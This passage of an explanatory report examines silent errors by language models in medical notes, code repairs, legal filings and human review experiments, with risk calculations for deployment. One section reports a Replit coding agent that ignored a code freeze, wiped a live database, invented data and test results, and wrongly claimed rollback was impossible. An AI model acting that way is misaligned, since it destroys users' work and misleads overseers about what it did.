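Fox and colleagues then reviewed a sample again using a more lenient definition of an error. With the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Clinicians who checked some of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts upheld 32 of the 33 that the models had confirmed. But one of the clinicians, a co-author, also judged nine rejected findings to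 be genuine errors. The published 31.3% is therefore better read as a rate of errors that are hard to dispute than as an estimate of all errors.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how 20 AI scribes performed in tests before the province approved them. Each received the same two simulated consultations. Nine invented information, including a statement that "no masses" were found when nobody had mentioned any. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, and there was no minimum accuracy requirement.

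Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that about 5,000 Ontario doctors use the scribes, and that a provincial minister replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in use with doctors. He is right that two recordings can't establish an error rate for clinics. But the test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are, because the vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

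Reports from clinics confirm that the problem persists in everyday use, though they don't measure how often it occurs. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including invented allergies and blood pressure readings. Some errors get past the clinician, and Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that English patients have found mistakes in their own records. One scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination.

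### Code that runs but does the wrong thing

Omissions also outnumber inventions in some software work. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports. Of the summary segments, 47.9% were missing information and 12.3% contained something invented. Tight length limits may explain some of the omissions. A developer who works from such a summary may start looking for the wrong problem.

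When a model writes the repair itself, the computer rejects code with invalid syntax and a test suite may catch other errors, but passing both checks doesn't establish that the repair is right. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human changes to open-source projects with versions written by models, ran the projects' tests and inspected all 212 changes by hand. Some of the models' versions fixed only a few of the places that needed fixing, and some changed nothing. An unchanged program passes every test it passed before, so a project's tests would not catch this failure if they never exercised the bug.

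Software updates are a common source of such errors because they can change a result without causing an error message. After one update, a program that used to write "Priority.HIGH" writes "3". After another, a function adds numbers more accurately, and its totals no longer match those stored in a company's ledger. For *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 73 repair tasks from documented changes of this kind in Python, Node.js and SQLite. They compared each repaired program with hidden requirements and measured how many wrong repairs would have passed an ordinary check before release.

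The researchers first tried every repair that could be assembled from a set of code fragments. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single unusual input, chosen by reading the notes that came with the update, reduced this to 6.5%, and the check still wrongly rejected only about 1% of correct repairs. These percentages depend on which fragments are in the set. When they added wrong repairs designed to look right on typical inputs, about 17% of those still passed with the extra input.

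In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. The ordinary check accepted 51.7% of the wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b that ran cleanly, and the extra input cut this to 11.4%. For GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model in the study, the figure fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that a better model may make fewer mistakes and that its mistakes are harder to catch.

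Security flaws are especially easy to miss this way, because a program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents repaired code from two sets of security problems. It confirmed 170 silent failures, about one for every six runs. Some agents left out a necessary protection, some added one that was too weak, and others introduced a new flaw. Tests and a review by a language model were not enough to detect these failures. The rate may be lower for everyday programming, since the tasks all concerned security. It could be higher for a company's private code, where Gao and colleagues expect more hallucinations because models have seen little of it in training.

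## Court rulings and incident reports

Court rulings sometimes describe how people who relied on a tool handled one of its errors, because judges ask lawyers how a false statement got into a brief and publish what they find out. Audits can measure how often a tool makes errors, but they rarely trace what happens to a single error afterward.

### Fourteen cases that did not exist

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), the federal judge Katherine Polk Failla gives an unusually full account of a lawyer citing nonexistent cases. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued many companies and individuals in New York for trademark infringement and other wrongs. In June 2025, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one defendant, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist.

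Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the passages Feldman quoted. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive legal database and couldn't verify some citations. He also asked MacMull to check a corrected brief, but MacMull refused. When Feldman falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem, MacMull reported it himself.

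Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His response appeared to quote *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 ruling on invented citations, but the words came from an article about that ruling. In August he submitted another brief, which cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. An American case citation gives the volume and page where the case can be found, but the two citations Feldman gave led to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet stores. The case he needed had a similar name, and he had cited it in earlier filings.

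Feldman testified at a hearing that he had found cases through Google. He said he then ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used an AI citation checker called Paxton, and ran the brief through AI again. He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself, because he had no time to visit a law library with a complete database. He suggested that the automated reviews had introduced the errors.

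Failla found that explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and Feldman had not verified them. The three reviews may therefore not have happened as he described. If they did, they either missed the invented cases or added some. Neither would be surprising if language models did the reviewing, since one model often shares another's mistakes. Failla added that Feldman would have broken the rules even if his account were entirely true. Under federal Rule 11, a lawyer who files a brief certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry, which at a minimum means reading the cases.

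In February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so the company lost without a decision on its arguments. She left the amount of damages for later. She chose this severe sanction mainly because Feldman had kept filing false citations after repeated warnings, and she noted that a client can't escape the consequences of its lawyer's acts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue its lawyer for malpractice.

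In October, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs (The National Law Review, 2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and had limited means. The two totals imply fees of about $42,090 before the cut. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, that is about 73 hours of work, including some on the fee request itself, whereas Feldman could probably have looked up 60 citations in less than a day.

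### Real cases cited for the wrong point

Checking whether the cited cases existed would have exposed Feldman's invented ones, but that check doesn't catch every false citation. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a service member representing himself sued over the collection of taxes tied to his restaurant. In September 2026, Judge Nina Wang wrote that several of his citations looked like AI hallucinations. According to The National Law Review, some named the wrong court, others identified a real case correctly but misdescribed it, and one stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Wang struck the objections that contained the errors, refused to let him file corrected ones, and ordered him to say whether he had used AI. She only suspected that he had, and people also misread cases without using AI.

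In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients there for two years because of errors in her submissions. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that she had used AI tools to draft them. She had cited nonexistent cases, nonexistent paragraphs of real judgments, and real cases that were irrelevant or plainly contradicted her argument. The court thought a quick search of its own database would have revealed many of the errors.

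The rulings suggest a scale of difficulty for anyone checking a citation:

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Flycatcher*, 14 cases | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists, but the citation names the wrong court | *Miller* | Comparing the citation with the record |
| The case exists, but the quotation or paragraph does not | *Flycatcher*, the Romanian lawyer | Searching the text of the judgment |
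| The case exists but does not support the point | The Romanian lawyer | Reading the judgment |
| The case decided the opposite | *Miller* | Reading the judgment |

The last two are harder to catch because the case's name, number and court are all correct. The lookup succeeds, and a busy reader may take that as confirmation of the argument too. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that such a case passes a check in KeyCite, a citation-checking tool, and that a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Someone has to read the decision and work out what it settled, which takes far longer than a lookup and requires legal judgment, and lawyers can disagree in good faith about the answer.

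Better research tools may shift errors towards this end of the scale, as web search did in the HalluHard tests. Legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17–33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstated law (quoted in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

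### Errors that opponents and judges missed

MacMull caught Feldman's errors because he checked another lawyer's brief. In *Dec v. Mullin* (Brennan, 2026), a Polish woman appealed the US government's refusal to grant her an immigration waiver, and her lawyer's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and a made-up quotation. The government's lawyers never pointed out these errors, so the Seventh Circuit judges had to ask about them at the hearing.

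The false citations were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeals court examines the decision it is reviewing. They mainly supported a rule that nobody disputed. An opponent has little reason to check citations for a point it accepts, so an invented case there can easily go unnoticed.

The woman's lawyer denied using AI and thought she had copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. Nobody established where the false citation came from. The judges found her denial plausible and imposed only a public reprimand. The woman lost her appeal for unrelated reasons. If the lawyer was right, the citation had entered the text that lawyers routinely reuse, and it could have spread further without anyone consulting a model again.

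Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) contrasts *Dec* with a New York bankruptcy case from the following month, in which opposing lawyers did spot invented cases in an emergency motion. They warned the side that had filed it, which then told the court about its errors.

Judges have also let errors through. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's temporary order against a state law that restricts teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, named the wrong parties, misquoted the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The court said that the draft should never have gone on the record and called the errors clerical. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit disagreed,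 cancelled a later injunction and gave the case to another judge. The order's errors were potentially more damaging than Feldman's, because people have to obey a court order while they contest it.

A firm can have sensible rules and still file false quotations. Goble reports in *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* that a Delaware judge fined a senior lawyer $2,500 in November 2026 for a brief full of invented quotations. The lawyer had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output, but in this case the experienced lawyer signed without checking. The judge did not penalise the firm.

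### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such rulings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The list also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out false citations that no court discussed.

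An entry on the list does not necessarily mean that someone was punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list in October, when it had 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. About four in five of the lawyers' entries did not name the AI tool, so the list can't show which tools make the most mistakes.

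The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and that may be right, but the latest figures will rise as older decisions are added. The list gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. A separate Canadian database doesn't show a decline. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 104 decisions for all of 2025 and 146 for the first nine months of 2026.

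None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. They also don't show who is most careless. In the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the 100 entries involved people without a lawyer. Lee warns that such figures describe the collection, not the relative error rates of different groups. People without lawyers may use AI more often, check it less, or receive closer scrutiny from judges. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered, but the counts leave out false citations that nobody noticed.

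The lists also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Of the 284 Canadian decisions on record in early November, 230 involved nonexistent cases, but this doesn't mean that four-fifths of AI's legal errors are of this kind. A clerk can establish in a minute that a case does not exist, and no lawyer can defend citing it. But a judge may take a misread case for a weak argument and reject it without asking where it came from.

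Litigation also exposes errors better than most work does. Lawyers file their papers with a court, the opposing side has a motive to challenge those papers, and most of the decisions they cite are in searchable databases. A false entry in a medical note or a company's internal report usually gets none of these checks.

### An agent's false account of a deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent and posting about his progress on X. He had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

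Lemkin had already complained that the agent was covering up bugs with made-up data and reports and misreporting test results. It also filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, although he had repeatedly told it not to invent data. Someone who opened the application would have seen correctly formatted records and might have concluded that it worked.

After the deletion, Lemkin asked whether he could restore the data. The agent replied that Replit's rollback function could not recover the database. He tried it anyway, and it worked. The agent's wrong answer could have made the damage permanent, because a user who believed it would have had no reason to try the rollback. The answer was also a confabulation, because the agent had no sound basis for it.

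The agent also wrote that it had deleted the data because it saw empty query results and panicked. The command log can establish what the agent ran, but not why. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause because, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, it may only imitate the way people explain themselves.

The public record of the incident comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and the company's reply, so it can't show how often Replit's agent behaved this way. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases. This limits what a mistaken agent can destroy but doesn't make the agent's reports more accurate.

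### Who bore the cost

In 2025, the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who was not paid to check the report, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department that published the report had caught the errors. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

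In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer misled by its website chatbot. The chatbot had told the grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The events date from November 2022 and the tribunal did not identify the technology, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one that did.

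American courts usually penalise the person who files papers containing invented citations, though penalties don't always change behaviour. The National Law Review describes a New York case brought by the company LiveVideo, in which one brief still contained a line from an AI tool introducing its "revised and more coherent version". The invented citations continued after a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and a ban on further motions, including in the brief opposing more sanctions. In June 2026 the court awarded the other side $85,056.

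The companies that make the models have been harder to hold liable, and two rulings from 2025 had different outcomes. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist the false claim that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had not taken the answer as fact.

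A court in Hamburg, by contrast, issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as the company's own statement. This ruling is compatible with the one on ChatGPT, because Grok's post was public while ChatGPT's answer went to one sceptical reader, and because an injunction only forbids repeating a claim. But when a warning protects the provider from liability, the user who believed the answer or the person it described bears the loss.

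## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

Courts expect lawyers to read the cases they cite, and clinics expect doctors to correct an AI scribe's draft before signing it. Such checks can catch errors. A person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's record of a personal assistant, but such records leave out errors that every reader missed. In an experiment, researchers know which answers are wrong, so they can count how many people accept them.

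People may accept a wrong answer because they don't know enough to question it. They may also accept it despite good evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

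That experiment did not involve a language model. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

### What readers infer from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a model's text alone whether its answer is right. In the first experiments, 122 American adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Participants scored about 0.59, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the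 information about likely errors that was in the models' probabilities.

In further experiments with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how much confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability, readers' judgments were noticeably better.

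However, participants' own answers did not improve. When they replaced a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is of limited use to someone who has no better source. Its usefulness also depends on the model's confidence being informative. These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that newer models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks.

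### Explanations, visible reasoning and sources

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning about a moral question and said whether it contained an error. The researchers had introduced errors into some of the texts. People flagged 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound texts.

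Of these errors, missing steps are the closest to a silent reasoning failure, and they were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered model reasoning. Some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to mention. Those who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. People flagged errors 50.4% of the time when the text was hedged and 40.5% when it sounded confident. Ordinary readers may do worse, because nobody asks them whether there is an error.

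Two other experiments compared ways of presenting a model's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight obscure yes-or-no questions with a model's help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave 125 people hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, with 25 people for each kind of presentation. In both experiments, half of the model's answers were wrong.

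| Task | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Obscure facts | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Obscure facts | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Obscure facts | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Exam problems | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam problems | Answer and full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
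| Exam problems | Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Exam problems | Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Exam problems | Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong facts very often partly because of which questions were chosen. The researchers picked ones that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so many participants would have given the wrong answer without any help. The differences between presentations are more informative. One-sided explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Arguments on both sides had the same two effects for the exam problems, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

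An explanation can help people notice an error if it contains a contradiction. In the first experiment, one answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Sources also helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't, though this may be partly because more careful people are more likely to open sources.

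### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The sources in that experiment were real and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict a wrong answer. A citation that seems to support a wrong answer may instead make people more likely to accept it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. After answering, the physicians saw a model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

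The model made these errors on its own; none were planted. When the model was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may simply have been more plausible. But the result is consistent with the court cases in which a real judgment appeared to support a false claim.

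Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

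Automation bias may explain only part of that loss. The comparison group received good advice, which may have improved their performance. Separating the two effects would require a third group of doctors who received no advice.

A warning aimed at the right cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. It may also overstate the benefit, because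 different models often make the same natural mistakes, and the light could be green for those.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results from a trial. Cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from a model called AMIE, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. However, the 6.5% figure relies on the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

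*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone. They should have done so if they reliably rejected the model's errors and kept its right answers. In the first trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In the two later trials, doctors did better with a model than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the model alone.

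### Programmers and generated code

Programmers can run the code they review, which should make errors easier to find. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. The paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. But labelling the revision as an AI's work had no clear effect. Developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

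In a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues with 28 students, knowing that a model had written the code led students to check more and improved their performance on some measures. But people can't catch errors in code they don't read, and Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated changes in a collection of GitHub projects received no review. When changes were reviewed, AI agents did much of the reviewing.

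Help from a model can also narrow a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a model's review as a starting point. Those who started with the model's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than those without it, but they did not find more of the serious problems or finish sooner.

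Models are more clearly useful when people use them to search for errors. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 people used a model to help write tests for a program with 38 known defects. They found 6.5 defects on average, and the best found 22. Nobody in the comparison group found more than 9. The researchers knew of these defects independently of the model, so this result doesn't show how well people catch a model's own mistakes.

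### Models as reviewers

Because people miss so many errors, developers increasingly use models as reviewers. Six models given the same task as Park and colleagues' readers detected 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions, generally at least as well as people, but only 30–68% of missing steps. In one test, instructions that listed the kinds of error to look for raised detection of missing steps from 31% to 79% with no increase in false alarms. Asking specifically about missing steps raised it to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the sound texts. The researchers did not test whether such a list would help people.

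*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on code. It uses 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that a person eventually confirmed. In half of them, human reviewers caught the bug before the change went into the project, and in the other half, people found it only afterwards. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments for 79.6% of the changes where reviewers had caught it beforehand and 64.2% of those where it was found afterwards.

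The agent therefore found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past the original review, but missed a fifth of those that human reviewers had caught. This is a good argument for using both agents and human reviewers. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found and doesn't count false alarms, so it doesn't compare the two directly. The best result had risen from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months, so models may soon miss far fewer. They did considerably worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the wider project. Some agents also accepted misleading comments in the code, a mistake that people make too.

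Errors in scientific papers have proved harder to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested automatic reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and three others did so in 15–21%. These systems used open-weight models, one of them very small, and the test had no human reviewers for comparison.

### When errors become rare

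People who monitor highly reliable machines tend to check them less than they should, a tendency researchers call complacency. In one study described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, which is a serious problem for pilots because their systems almost never fail.

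Better language models might have the same effect on their users, but this is mostly an inference from older automation. An experiment in which half of the answers are wrong can't show how people behave after reading hundreds of good ones. Even if users do pay less attention, fewer errors may still get past them. Suppose a model errs in 10% of its answers and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so that 2 wrong answers in 100 get through. If the error rate drops to 1% and the reviewer then catches only 40%, 0.6 in 100 get through. That is a 70% drop in missed errors, compared with a 90% drop in the model's errors.

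Many of the experiments also differ from real work. They were short, and participants in several were told not to look anything up, although a careful person would normally check that way. Palod and colleagues' participants could earn at most $2 for good judgment, while a lawyer who misses an error can lose a client's case. Higher stakes should encourage checking, though deadlines and fatigue discourage it. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than a model's own.

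A trial of a specialised system for lung pathology, which is not a language model, comes closer to conditions in which errors are rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and it led pathologists into an error in 12 of those. The 12 errors were 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the readings in which the system was wrong. Pathologists may be more alert during a trial than in ordinary work.

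## How these failures change deployment decisions

An organisation considering a language model has to weigh the benefits against errors that may give no sign. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the damage it would do. For silent failures, a decision-maker also needs to know how likely someone is to notice the error, and whether its effects would still be reversible by then.

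The frequency, severity, detectability and reversibility of these errors are all hard to estimate. Frequency depends on the questions, the wording, the tools and the definition of an error, so the same model can have very different error rates on different tests. Benchmark scores rarely account for severity. The chance of detection depends on the reader, and records of real use leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Reversibility depends partly on how soon an error is detected. For example, a bank can often stop a mistaken payment on the same day but not a month later. The personal assistant that Wu studied went 60 days without a working external backup, and any file lost in that time might have been lost for good.

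### Errors that nobody catches

The number of errors that get past review is

undetected errors = volume × error rate × share missed

Suppose a company produces 10,000 outputs with a model that is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers miss 30% of the errors. Then 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 60 errors get through. Now suppose the company switches to a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, but its reviewers miss 60% of the errors because the remaining ones are harder to spot and the reviewers have grown used to good work. Then 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 60 errors still get through.

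The company would probably think things had improved a great deal, because its reviewers caught 140 errors with the old model and catch only 40 with the new one, a fall of 71%. If the company therefore tripled its use of the model, undetected errors would rise to 180.

The figures are invented, but both reasons for the higher miss rate have some support. In the experiment on software updates, the strongest model's wrong programs passed an improved check more often than a weaker model's did. Studies of older automation found that people check reliable machines less carefully. Neither result shows that the two effects usually cancel out a gain in accuracy, so a company has to measure its own reviewers' miss rate. It can slip known errors into their work and count how many they find.

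The severity of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose each of the 10,000 outputs saves $5 of staff time, or $50,000 in total. Of the 60 undetected errors, 59 cost $100 each and one costs $100,000. The errors cost $105,900 in total, so the company loses $55,900 overall. A pilot with 1,000 of these outputs would include the expensive error one time in ten. The other nine times, it would show savings of $5,000 and losses of about $600, and the company would go ahead with the deployment.

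Agents make such lopsided losses more likely because one command can do a lot of damage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites coding agents that deleted production databases or wiped a user's home directory with a single tool call.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

A clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

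p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: with no failures in n trials, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

Suppose a supplier claims that its medical scribe makes a dangerous error in at most 1 note in 10,000. By the rule of three, a hospital would need to check about 30,000 notes and find no dangerous errors to support that claim with 95% confidence. If the doctors who compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts had found nothing wrong, they could have ruled out only error rates above about 1 in 150. Ontario tested each scribe on two simulated consultations. The rule is inaccurate for so few tests, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78%, so a scribe that passed both could still fail on most consultations.

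The required number of test cases grows with each failure found. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates it for a simulated walking robot whose failure rate should be at most 5%, with 90% confidence. The test needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. For the hospital's limit of 1 dangerous error in 10,000 notes, at 95% confidence, one such error raises the requirement from 30,000 notes to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

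Silent failures make the notes harder to test than the robot, because a note can look fine and be wrong. If checkers miss 30% of dangerous errors, finding none in 30,000 notes limits only the rate of errors they can catch. To support the same claim about all dangerous errors, the hospital needs about 43,000 notes with none found. Checking even 30,000 notes at ten minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo and Pan, 2026) describes the same problem for agents. Testers often have no sure way to judge whether a run was correct, runs vary, and there is no accepted measure of how much testing is enough.

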